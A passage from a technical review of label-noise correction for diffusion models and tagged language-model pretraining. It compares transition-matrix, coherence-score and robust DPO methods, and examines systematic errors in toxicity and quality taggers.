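| Dataset and noise | Uncorrected | TDSM | SBDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 11.3 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 38.6 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 71.7 | 59.8 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 20% | 16.3 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | 29.7 | 18.1 | 13.6 |
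| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 77.6 | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 98.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 |

SBDC did better than TDSM in every row, and the two can be combined. At 80% symmetric noise, adding SBDC's discriminator to a TDSM model lowered CW-FID from 59.9 to 37.1.

The comparison is not quite fair to TDSM, since the main noise detector used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of captioned images. These features contain information about the classes that doesn't come from the noisy labels. At the highest noise rate, 80%, 79.8% of the images the detector flagged were mislabelled, which is no better than flagging images at random if every changed label was wrong. It is unclear why SBDC still helped so much at that rate.

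The instance-dependent noise was fairly mild too. Each image's chance of being mislabelled was drawn at random, and its pixels influenced only which wrong label it received. The correctly labelled cats were therefore a random sample of all cats. A real labeller probably makes more mistakes on unusual cats, and SBDC would then steer the model toward typical ones.

Tests on real labelling errors do not show whether SBDC improves class control, because none of the published scores for the two datasets used, Clothing1M and Food101, measures whether the images match their labels. FID improved from 4.34 to 4.17 on Clothing1M and worsened from 3.74 to 4.41 on Food101, a noisy set of food photographs.

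The discriminator added less than 1% to the sampling time on CIFAR-10 and about 5% on Clothing1M. Training it took 50 to 200 passes over the data, but it is much smaller than the generator. For a language model, a developer could train such a discriminator on a sample of the corpus after pretraining, so the main model would not need a second pass. Steering would take more computation, because the discriminator would have to compare candidate continuations as the model writes, much like the decoding rule of Maini and colleagues. The developer would also need a noise detector for text, or a sample with trustworthy labels.

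### Telling the model how reliable each label is

The simplest approach keeps the noisy labels and adds a second input. In *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024) give each image a coherence score between 0 and 1 for how well its annotation fits. The diffusion model receives both the annotation and the score, and its loss function does not change. At generation, the user supplies a label with a score of 1.

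If the errors are otherwise class-conditional, the model learns a separate mixture for each score c:

p(x | ỹ, c) = Σ_y P(y | ỹ, c) · p(x | y)

In the example of 1,000 documents, 30 of the 885 tagged "good" were bad. Suppose 600 of these 885 have a high score, and only 6 of the 600 are bad. A model trained on the scores as well as the tags would then produce bad text for 1% of requests for "good" with a high score, compared with 3.4% of requests for "good" alone. It would still learn about language from the other 285 documents, 24 of which are bad. This method does not remove errors that receive a high score, and it does not help if the scores are unrelated to the errors.

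Coherence scores also work for captions. Free text has no fixed list of classes and so no ordinary transition matrix, but a program can estimate how well a caption fits its image. Dufour and colleagues scored millions of web images with MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP, and sorted them by score into eight equal groups. They compared their method with ordinary training, with dropping the three lowest groups, and with giving low-scoring images less weight in the loss.

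| Method | FID on CLIP features (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Weighting | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Filtering | 85.8 | 26.52 |
| Coherence score | 69.4 | 26.16 |

The coherence score greatly improved the images, but filtering did slightly better on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP score has the same weakness as the toxicity scores of Korbak and colleagues, because a model closely related to CLIP also scored the training data. A small study provides more independent evidence. Its 36 participants preferred the images from coherence-aware training 95% of the time for quality and 89% of the time for fit to the prompt.

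For class labels, Dufour and colleagues created the noise by sampling labels from a classifier's predictions, and derived the coherence score from the uncertainty of the same predictions. Their method followed the labels better than ordinary training did and produced better images than filtering. When they set the score to zero, the model's output no longer depended on the label and its accuracy fell to chance. The test was favourable because the classifier that produced the errors also provided the estimate of how likely they were. Dufour and colleagues name unreliable scores as their method's main limitation.

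The low-score setting can also strengthen control. At each sampling step, the program computes one prediction with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0, then moves the image further in the direction from the second prediction to the first. This is a version of classifier-free guidance, which normally compares predictions with and without the label. It requires two network evaluations per step instead of one.

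One-pass pretraining could easily supply what this method needs. Korbak and colleagues already had a score for every sentence but reduced it to "good" or "bad". They could have written the score into the tag in, say, eight levels, without a second pass or extra computation at generation. The five quality labels of Cui and colleagues record how good a document is, not how certain the grader was, but a developer could tag both. A text tagger's certainty may not be accurate enough for this, however.

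### Can a few wrong labels help?

Some evidence also suggests that a small share of wrong labels can improve a diffusion model. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CC3M, a set of captioned web images. They replaced up to 20% of the class labels with random ones, or swapped captions between images. With up to 7.5% corruption, the models generated more varied images with better FID scores than models trained on clean data. More corruption generally made the images worse again.

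Their explanation is that exact labels let a model stay too close to its training images. In a simplified model where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, they prove that slightly disturbing the label at random spreads out the generated points and brings their distribution closer to the true one. The proven gain shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. The theorem covers disturbances to the numbers that represent a label, not the replacement of one class with another.

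The benefit doesn't require wrong labels. Chen, Han and colleagues kept the labels correct and added a little random noise to the label embeddings, the vectors that represent the labels inside the network. FID on ImageNet fell from 9.44 to 6.91, a larger improvement than they got from corrupting a fixed share of the labels.

The result is also compatible with the harm that other researchers measured, because most of the scores, like FID, don't measure whether an image matches the requested class. Nguyen Cong and colleagues measured both image quality and how well the labels controlled the images on CIFAR-10. With 20% symmetric noise, FID improved from 5.68 to 5.11, but the classification accuracy score, which reflects label control, fell from 73.5 to 69.4. Their noise rate was well above 7.5%, so this does not settle what happens with slight corruption, and Chen, Han and colleagues did find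 a better fit to the prompt in their caption experiments.

Classifier-free guidance may account for some of that. When label errors are random and spread over many classes, the mislabeled images under each label resemble a random sample of the whole dataset. Guidance pushes each generated image away from that overall distribution, so it can cancel some of the contamination. It would help less if the errors always came from one similar class.

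Adding a little noise to the tag embeddings would be easy when pretraining a language model in a single pass. This may help less than it does for images, since a model that sees each document once has less opportunity to copy its training data. Leaving wrong tags in place for the same purpose would make little sense, especially if some of the documents tagged "good" are dangerous.

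## What would the correction look like in a language model?

A language model can use forward correction much as the image generators do. During training, it would compute the probability of each document under every clean tag, and the loss would combine these probabilities, weighted by the entries of the reverse matrix S. A brief search found no published version of this for tagged pretraining, so the formulas below are untested derivations from the image methods. The most similar tested methods come from preference finetuning, where people or programs pick the better of two answers and sometimes pick wrongly. The derivation assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that the developer knows S.

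### A loss for documents with doubtful tags

Let p(x | y) be the probability that the model gives to document x when the clean tag y comes first. By the mixture formula, the documents with observed tag ỹ follow a blend of the clean distributions, so the corrected loss for one document is

loss = −log Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · p(x | y)

Ordinary tagged training uses the loss −log p(x | ỹ). In the two-tag example, the corrected loss for a document tagged "good" is −log [0.966 · p(x | good) + 0.034 · p(x | bad)].

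Averaged over all documents with a given tag, this loss is lowest when the blend equals the true distribution of those documents. If the model reaches that point for every tag, then for any document x

S p_model(x) = S p_clean(x)

where each p is a column of probabilities with one entry per clean tag. If S has an inverse, the two columns are equal and the model has learned the clean distributions. S has an inverse whenever T does, as long as every class and every tag occurs in the corpus. The remaining conditions are the same as for the image methods.

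The gradient of the loss is

∇loss = −Σ_y w(y) · ∇ log p(x | y), where w(y) = S(ỹ, y) · p(x | y) / Σ_k S(ỹ, k) · p(x | k)

The weight w(y) is the posterior probability P(y | ỹ, x), the same kind of quantity that Na and colleagues use in TDSM. They had to train a separate classifier to estimate it because a diffusion model does not directly give the probability of an image. With a language model, which gives the probability of a passage directly, the weights can be calculated from values already computed for the loss.

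Suppose a document carries the tag "good", but the model finds it 100 times likelier under "bad". The weight of "bad" is then 0.034 × 100 / (0.034 × 100 + 0.966), or 78%. That share of the update improves the model's predictions under "bad", and the other 22% improves those under "good". If the document is 10,000 times likelier under "bad", the weight of "bad" rises to 99.7%. Long documents can easily reach such ratios, since a difference of 2% per token compounds to a factor of 10,000 after about 465 tokens.

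The weights are less useful early in training because a new model's predictions hardly depend on the tag. At that point p(x | good) and p(x | bad) are nearly equal, so the weights are approximately the entries of S. They become informative only as the two distributions separate. A developer could start with ordinary tagged training and switch to the corrected loss later without changing the optimum.

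### How the weights change along a document

The mixture also has a token-by-token form. Write h for the tokens so far. The prediction for the next token under an observed tag is

p(next token | ỹ, h) = Σ_y P(y | ỹ, h) · p(next token | y, h)

where P(y | ỹ, h) is proportional to S(ỹ, y) · p(h | y). Before the first token these weights are the entries of S. Each new token multiplies the weight of every class by that token's probability under the class, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. In TDSM the weights change with diffusion time in much the same way, with an empty prefix corresponding to an image of pure noise.

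The table shows the weight of the bad class in the two-tag example.

| Probability of the prefix in bad text relative to good text | Document tagged "good" | Document tagged "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 61% |
| 10 | 26% | 94% |
| 100 | 78% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.9% |

The middle column also describes an uncorrected model that receives the "good" tag, because such a model learns exactly this mixture. When it writes from the tag alone, about 3.4% of its documents are bad, since it rarely produces a bad-looking opening. But a user can supply one, and if that prompt is 100 times more likely in bad text than in good text, bad continuations get a weight of 78% even with the "good" tag. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved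 part whose weights shift with the prompt.

A perfectly corrected model would continue any prompt as good documents do, but in practice the correction is least reliable after prompts like these. As the prefix becomes more typical of bad text, both columns of the table approach 100%, and the training data provide less evidence of how a good document would continue. The diffusion version has the same weakness, but its sampler seldom reaches the equivalent images, whereas a language model's user can type such a prefix directly. Clean tags would help only partly, since few good documents begin this way.

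Mixing the predictions at every token with the constants from S would be simpler, but that loss would be right only if a document could change class at random between one token and the next. For the prefix that is 100 times likelier in bad text, solving for the optimum as Na and colleagues did for images gives a "good" prediction that still takes 77% of its weight from bad text, compared with 78% without correction. The solution may also require negative probabilities under the "bad" tag, which a language model cannot produce. If good and bad text have no next tokens in common at this point, the best solution without negative probabilities puts 86% of the "good" prediction on bad tokens, which is worse than no correction.

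Constant weights worked nearly as well as posterior weights for images, perhaps because sampling rarely reaches the points where constant weights fail. That is less likely to hold for a language model, which has to continue whatever a user types.

The whole-document loss has one advantage over TDSM. Its gradient applies the final weights, those after the last token, to every token in the document. If the last paragraph shows that a document is bad, the update for the first sentence reflects that. TDSM computes its weights for each picture from the noisy version, even when the clean picture is available.

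### Replacing tags at random

A developer might instead try to undo the noise by randomly reassigning the tags. For each document tagged "good", a program would keep the tag with probability 96.6% and change it to "bad" with probability 3.4%. For documents tagged "bad", it would use the probabilities in the other row of S. The new tags would have the right overall frequencies, 90% "good" and 10% "bad".

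The new tags would also be less accurate than the old ones, because the program doesn't use the text. Of the 30 bad documents tagged "good", about 29 would keep that tag. Of the 70 bad documents correctly tagged "bad", about 27 would change to "good". The "good" class would contain about 56 bad documents out of 900, or 6.3%, up from 3.4%. Good documents would rise from 39% to 56% of the "bad" class.

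On average, this procedure minimises −Σ_y S(ỹ, y) · log p(x | y), where the logarithm is inside the sum. By Jensen's inequality, this loss is never smaller than the corrected loss, but the two have different minima.

Random replacement does work if the program draws the new tag from the posterior weights, which depend on the text. The average gradient then equals the gradient of the corrected loss. A clearly bad document would nearly always get the tag "bad", whatever the tagger had assigned.

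### The cost of training

The corrected loss requires the probability of each document under every tag. Because the tag comes first, it affects everything the network computes afterward, so the runs for different tags cannot reuse each other's computation. With K tags, the direct method takes K forward passes and K backward passes per document instead of one of each. Two tags double the training compute, and the five quality labels used by Cui and colleagues multiply it by five.

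Drawing one tag from the posterior weights takes less computation, because the model still needs K forward passes to compute the weights but only one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about (K + 2) / 3 times the usual amount, or 1.3 times for two tags, 2.3 times for five, and 282 times for 844 mutually exclusive tags. A much smaller model could compute the weights, so that the main model needs only one forward and one backward pass, but any errors in the small model's weights would carry over.

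This method also avoids two problems with TDSM's training shortcut, which skips classes with small weights and updates the network only through the observed label. It would still draw a class with a weight of 0.4% once in 250 documents on average, so that class would still contribute.

Tags on individual sentences, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, are harder to correct. Their model predicts each sentence from all the earlier tags and sentences. With two possible tags per sentence, a 20-sentence document has about a million possible sequences of clean tags, and the exact loss would have to sum over all of them.

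One way around this is to hide the earlier tags, so that each sentence depends only on its own tag and the earlier text. S would no longer be constant, though, because a sentence that follows several insults is more likely to be bad. The tagger's matrix T would stay the same under class-conditional noise, and a model that predicts tags as well as text can supply the changing class frequencies. For a sentence s with observed tag ỹ after earlier text h, the loss is

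−log Σ_y p(y | h) · T(y, ỹ) · p(s | y, h)

This takes roughly one pass per tag and another over the untagged text.

### Correcting a finished model

A developer who has already trained an ordinary tagged model could correct its output instead. In the two-tag example, solving the two mixture equations for the good class gives

p(x | good) = 1.059 · p(x | tagged "good") − 0.059 · p(x | tagged "bad")

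The subtraction removes exactly the bad text that contaminates the "good" tag. The "bad" class needs larger coefficients (1.681 and −0.681) because its tag is less reliable.

Here x is a whole sequence. Applying the same two numbers to each next-token prediction would repeat the mistake of constant weights. The correct prediction for the next token is

λ · p(next token | tagged "good", h) − (λ − 1) · p(next token | tagged "bad", h)

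with λ = 1.059 / (1.059 − 0.059 R). R is the probability of the prefix under the "bad" tag divided by its probability under the "good" tag, according to the uncorrected model.

At the start of a document, R is 1 and λ is 1.059. After a prefix that is 100 times more likely in truly bad text, R is 14 and λ is 4.6. After a prefix that is 1,000 times more likely, λ is 37, so an error of 0.001 in each of the two predictions could shift the result by 0.07. With exact probabilities, R stays below 18. A real model's estimate of R could exceed 18, and the formula would then give a meaningless result, so an implementation needs an upper limit on λ.

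A safer version works on whole passages. The model writes a passage under the "good" tag, and a program computes R for the complete text. The program then keeps the passage with probability 1 − 0.056 R, or discards it if this number is negative. It keeps about 94% of passages when there is no prompt, but only 22% when the prompt is 100 times more likely in bad text. Each draft needs one extra scoring pass, while the token-by-token version runs the model twice for every token. With more than two tags, both versions generally need one run for every tag.

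Both also require the model's unmodified probabilities. Korbak and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and removed the least likely tokens at each step, as developers commonly do. These settings change the distribution of the drafts, so the subtraction would no longer cancel the bad text exactly.

### How this differs from guidance

Guidance also compares two predictions, but it combines their logarithms. For tags, a simple version doubles each token's log-probability under "good", subtracts its log-probability under "bad", and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1.

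Suppose the first token is an insult in 10% of bad documents and no good ones, and a greeting in 10% of good documents and 1% of bad ones. The table groups all other tokens together.

| First token | Truly good text | Uncorrected "good" tag | Subtraction | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0% | 0.34% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Greeting | 10% | 9.7% | 10% | 18.7% |
| Anything else | 90% | 90.0% | 90% | 81.3% |

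Guidance makes the insult much rarer but cannot reduce its probability to zero. It also nearly doubles the share of greetings, because it amplifies every difference between the two tags, including those that need no correction. But it never produces a negative probability, so it tolerates errors in the model better.

*Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Handke et al., 2025) explains the difference by what each method assumes about the model's errors. Ordinary guidance assumes that the learned distribution is a product of the correct distribution and a contaminating one, each raised to some power, whereas subtraction assumes a weighted sum of the two. Class-conditional label noise produces a weighted sum, which favours subtraction in this case.

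Their method subtracts part of the image model's unlabelled distribution, with a strength that depends on the current image. The formula for that strength has the same form as λ above, and they also cap it. The method did significantly better than ordinary guidance on ImageNet photographs, which is encouraging, but they did not test it on wrong labels or on text.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that ordinary guided diffusion also fails to sample from the sharpened distribution that motivated it. Strong guidance pushes samples toward the edge of the requested class, and if the learned score has any error, strong enough guidance pushes them outside it. Token-by-token guidance in text has a similar problem, because rescaling the probabilities at each token gives different results from rescaling the probabilities of whole passages.

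### Why the GAN method does not carry over directly

The corrected GANs flip the labels of generated images and use a discriminator to compare the result with the training data, without computing a mixture. Likelihood training has no discriminator and draws no samples. It only assigns probabilities to existing documents, and flipping the tags on those documents would add a second round of errors.

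A developer could add the missing parts, but generating a document takes one step per token, whereas a single pass can score every token of an existing document. The discriminator's gradient also cannot pass through a discrete choice of token the way it passes through an image's pixels. Developers have little reason to try, because a GAN flips labels to simulate a noisy distribution that a language model can compute directly.

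### Preference labels with a known flip rate

The closest experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which finetunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A label marks one answer in each pair as better. Here h is the model's margin, which measures how much finetuning has raised the probability of the marked answer relative to the other. The model's probability that the marked answer is really better is σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−h), and ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(h).

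If each label is reversed with probability ε, three corrected losses are possible:

- Forward correction: −log [(1 − ε) · σ(h) + ε · σ(−h)]
- Conservative DPO (cDPO): −(1 − ε) · log σ(h) − ε · log σ(−h)
- Robust DPO (rDPO): [−(1 − ε) · log σ(h) + ε · log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first is the counterpart of the corrected loss for tags. cDPO moves the logarithm inside the sum, which amounts to flipping the labels a second time. If one answer is always better and 30% of the labels are wrong, the optimal predicted probability that this answer is better is 58% under cDPO and 70% under ordinary DPO.

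Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO, a form of backward correction whose average over the noise equals the clean loss. They show that at a flip rate of ε, it needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 25 times as much when ε is 40%. They set the first loss aside because its average differs from the clean loss, but its minimum is still in the right place, by the same argument as for forward correction in classifiers.

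In their main test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which had reversed labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results. With the noisy labels, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO with clean labels also averaged 0.99. The task was easy, however, because the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores.

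A harder test gave less impressive results. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, finetuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons, with some of the labels reversed at random. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each method's answers above those of DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means the method did as well as that baseline.

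| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered roughly 85% of the loss at a flip rate of 10%, but only 35% at a rate of 30%. The flips were random and the rate was exact, so these were favourable conditions. One possible reason is that the rDPO loss has no lower limit. The model can keep reducing it by increasing the margin on pairs it has memorised, including reversed ones. Forward correction cannot reward this without limit, because its loss never falls below −log(1 − ε).

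cDPO did worse than no correction in both tests. *CompassDPO* (2026) found otherwise on a set of safety preferences, where cDPO and rDPO both slowed the decline. Even there, performance dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

The last column of the table shows the new method of Luo and colleagues, which gives each comparison its own reliability weight and lowers that weight when the model strongly disagrees with the label. It matched *PLC-DPO* (2026), which sorts pairs into correct, reversed and tied. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, with win rates of 52.8% and 53.8%, so their advantage does not come only from undoing the added noise. PLC-DPO did as well as the new method even though only 10% to 30% of its correction fell on reversed pairs, no more than chance.

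Forward correction appears mainly in the simulations of Luo and colleagues, which used a linear model with known parameters. When labels were flipped at random, a likelihood that includes the flip rate had an average error of 0.385, compared with 0.406 for rDPO and 0.632 for DPO. When no labels were wrong, its error was 0.311 and DPO's was 0.162, so correcting for noise that was not there increased the error.

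### Posterior weights for preferences

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, come closest to the posterior-weighted gradient for tags. If the model gives the observed preference a probability p, and the annotator is right with probability η, then the probability that the label is correct is

w = p · η / [p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η)]

The loss weights the observed preference by w and the reversed one by 1 − w. The program recomputes the weights as the model improves and estimates each annotator's η from the average weight of their labels. With η fixed, the gradient is the same as in forward correction. For tagged pretraining, the tagger would take the annotator's place, with one error rate for each class.

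Cao and colleagues describe the same early stage as above, when an untrained model gives p ≈ 0.5, so w is close to η and the method starts out like cDPO. Later, w approaches 1 for labels that match the model's predictions and 0 for labels that contradict them. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the method raised win rates by up to 7 points across four finetuning algorithms and two models. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the annotators' true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences.

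Luo and colleagues' method flagged reversed labels more accurately after the model had trained for longer. After one pass through the data, between 17% and 42% of the labels it flagged were actually reversed, depending on the flip rate. After a second pass, the range was 24% to 50%. Pretraining often makes only one pass, so documents seen early in training would get poor weights.

Documents offer more evidence than preferences do, however. Luo and colleagues prove that even with a perfect model, any method for detecting whether a single label is reversed has an error rate of at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin and the label is equally likely to be reversed or correct beforehand. For a margin of 1, that is 27%. For a document, the likelihood ratio between the two classes replaces e^|d|, and a ratio of 100 gives an error rate of about 1%.

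rDPO assumes one flip rate for all pairs, and Cao and colleagues assume one error rate for each annotator. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each example, and reverses the direction of training when this probability exceeds one half.

### The missing test on tagged pretraining

The same brief search, limited to papers from 2025 onward, found no experiment that deliberately corrupted the tags in a pretraining corpus, with or without a correction, though one may well exist elsewhere.

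The closest results involve noise in the text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) corrupted the training text of 160-million-parameter models in several ways, such as shuffling tokens. Training first on structured synthetic data lowered the final loss, and it helped more as the noise increased. *ESLM* (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model with random tokens in place of 5% or 10% of those it had to predict. At 5%, concentrating training on selected tokens reached the target loss with less computation. Neither experiment tested intact text with a wrong tag in front of it.

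The Python task from Korbak and colleagues would suit a first test. Its style checker defines the clean label almost exactly, so researchers could flip a known share of the tags and then use the checker to score what the model writes under each tag.

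## Do the errors in document tags fit the assumptions?

The errors in document tags mostly do not fit the assumptions. The matrix methods assume that errors are random within each true class, but an automatic tagger gives the same text the same tag every time, and its mistakes cluster on particular kinds of text. The matrix T then describes the average error rate correctly but gives the wrong correction. In the worst case, the corrected loss for language models has the same optimum as ordinary training.

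### The same text gets the same tag

A tagger that computes a score and compares it with a threshold always gives the same text the same tag. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, a sentence that Detoxify scored on the wrong side of the threshold got the wrong tag every time it occurred, so repeated copies could not average out the error.

Language models used as taggers are nearly as consistent. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments for toxicity twice, in separate batches, and 2.4% of the labels changed.

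A miss rate of 30% therefore gives the same T whether each bad document has a 30% chance of passing as good, as the matrix methods assume, or 30% of bad documents always pass and the rest never do.

### Blatant and subtle documents

Suppose that 90% of the documents in a corpus are good, 7% are blatantly bad and 3% are subtly bad. The tagger catches every blatant document and misses every subtle one. It also marks 5% of the good documents as bad, chosen at random for now. This gives the same matrix T as the earlier two-tag example, so a developer who knew only T could not tell this tagger from the earlier one.

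The inversion formula for the "good" class was 1.059 · p(x | tagged "good") − 0.059 · p(x | tagged "bad"). The table shows this formula applied to 1,000 documents.

| Type | Tagged "good" | Tagged "bad" | Share of "good", uncorrected | Share of "good", corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 855 | 45 | 96.6% | 100% |
| Blatantly bad | 0 | 70 | 0% | −3.6% |
| Subtly bad | 30 | 0 | 3.4% | +3.6% |

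The corrected shares add up to 100%, but the share of blatant text is −3.6%, which is impossible. The formula subtracts the kind of bad text found under the "bad" tag, which is blatant, but the bad text under the "good" tag is subtle. The share of subtle bad text rises slightly instead of falling.

The same calculation works for any type of bad text. If n documents out of 1,000 are of that type and the tagger misses a fraction m of them, the formula leaves this many under "good":

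n · (m − 0.30) / 0.65

The formula removes a type exactly only if the tagger misses it at the average rate of 30%. It leaves part of any type with a higher miss rate and subtracts too much of any type with a lower one.

The exact correction in this example would require negative probabilities, which a language model cannot produce. At the optimum the model can reach with the corrected loss, 3.3% of the text under "good" is subtle, compared with 3.4% without correction. The "bad" class improves more, with its share of good documents falling from 39% to 19%.

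Even that improvement depends on the 45 wrongly marked good documents being a random sample. If they too are of a recognisable kind, the model can predict every tag from the text. The corrected loss is then lowest at the same distributions that ordinary tagged training learns, so the correction changes nothing. The better a language model can predict the tagger's output, the closer it comes to this case. Detoxify has about 124 million parameters, so a large model can probably learn many of the patterns in its tagging.

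Filtering finished passages does not help either. The filter compares how likely a passage is under the two tags, and it keeps all the subtle text because that text never occurs under "bad". The only passages it discards are good ones, which raises the subtle share to 3.5%.

### Measured error patterns

Several studies have looked for patterns in the errors of classifiers that label or filter text. Some tested moderation systems on social media posts rather than pretraining taggers on web pages, but developers build both kinds of classifier from similar models.

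Yue and Vance compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words, such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The pattern also held among comments of similar length, which matters because longer comments might both contain more of these words and offend more often.

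Yue and Vance then replaced the second-person words, for example changing "you" to "they". In non-toxic comments with three second-person words, this lowered Haiku's flag rate by 13 percentage points. All seven language models they tested had the same bias. Detoxify's standard version had it too, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 8.4%. The version that Korbak and colleagues used showed a weaker effect, though its training data included labels from the same collection of comments.

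The study also directly tests error-rate correction. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels make toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. The raters' labels show a fall of 0.12 points. The textbook correction, which for two classes amounts to inverting T, assumes that errors are independent of a comment's position. Even with accurate error rates, it raised the false trend to 2.02 points per level.

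Classifiers can also mislabel text that quotes or reports harmful content. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built two classifiers to find harmful web pages in pretraining data. One was a prompt for GPT-4o, and the other, HarmFormer, was a small model trained on the prompt's labels. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. The prompt often made the same mistake, so HarmFormer seems to have learned it from those labels. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes a similar failure, in which systems misjudge replies that quote hateful words to object to them.

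HarmFormer's miss rates also differ greatly between kinds of harm. It found 88% of the pages that the GPT-4o prompt had labelled as harmful sexual content, but only 44% of those labelled as hate and violence. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o with this prompt found 87% of the harmful sexual content and 61% of the hate and violence. If a developer merged both kinds into one "harmful" tag, a larger share of the hate and violence pages would lack the tag, which is a milder version of the blatant-and-subtle example.

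Sometimes a document's words alone are not enough to determine its class. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. Cohen's kappa between the systems and these judges ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a safety classifier designed for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The posts were deliberately hard cases, so the results provide little evidence about average accuracy, but they show that errors can be close to certain for one kind of text.

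Dialect matters too, although the evidence is less clean. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 pretraining filters on web texts and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. But an automatic classifier had selected the texts, and when native speakers checked its most confident choices in another corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter should remove, so part of the difference may come from spam.

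A second experiment by Deas and colleagues used transcribed conversations, tweets and song lyrics in the dialect. Most filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, so the source of a text affects its score even within one dialect. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, a language model was worst at predicting the terms with the lowest quality scores. Toxicity scores were not significantly related to how well the model predicted a term, so quality filters may keep more of this slang out of training data than toxicity filters do.

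These are errors on good text, and the matrix correction can make them worse. If the 45 good documents marked "bad" in the example were all in one dialect, that dialect would make up 5% of truly good text, but the inversion formula would give it a share of −2.3%.

Error rates also vary with document format. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) tested classifiers for identifying high-quality Arabic web pages. On one loosely structured set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but did not correctly identify a single high-quality page. For that source, the "high" tag carries no useful information, and an average matrix cannot restore it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers can pick up irrelevant features such as text length. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled lines as toxic for mildly rude expressions like "shut up".

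Experiments on noisy pretraining labels have mostly left out systematic errors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data and studied classifier errors by flipping labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. But they describe their own labels as noisy "in systematic ways", which random flips do not reproduce.

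### Training on every tag

There is a correction that works for any pattern of errors and doesn't use T. The model trains on each document under every tag, and the loss weights each tag by the true probability that it fits the text:

loss(x) = −Σ_y P(y | x) · log p_model(x | y)

Since p(x) · P(y | x) = π(y) · p(x | y), the average loss over the corpus is

−Σ_x p(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · log p_model(x | y) = −Σ_y π(y) Σ_x p(x | y) · log p_model(x | y)

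For each tag, the inner sum on the right is the ordinary training loss on clean data, which is lowest when p_model(x | y) = p(x | y). This completes the proof, which makes no assumption about the tagger. The observed tag does not appear in the loss because a tag that follows from the text adds no information beyond the text itself.

Drawing one tag per document from P(y | x) again gives the same loss on average, so the method needs little extra computation.

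P(y | x) is hard to find. If a careful reader could always tell good documents from bad ones, it would be 0 or 1 for every document, and knowing it would mean having the clean labels. For texts whose class depends on who is speaking, such as the posts with reclaimed slurs, it lies between 0 and 1.

### Why a calibrated score is not enough

Many taggers produce a score that looks like this probability. Developers can calibrate it so that 90% of the documents with a score of 0.9 are good. But calibration only guarantees that the score is right on average across all documents that share it, so it gives P(y | score) rather than the P(y | x) that the proof requires.

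Suppose the tagger in the blatant-and-subtle example gives a score of 0.966 to every document it tags "good" and 0.391 to every other document. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but because there are only two score levels, weighted training is the same as replacing tags at random according to S. This raises the share of bad text under "good" from 3.4% to 6.3%.

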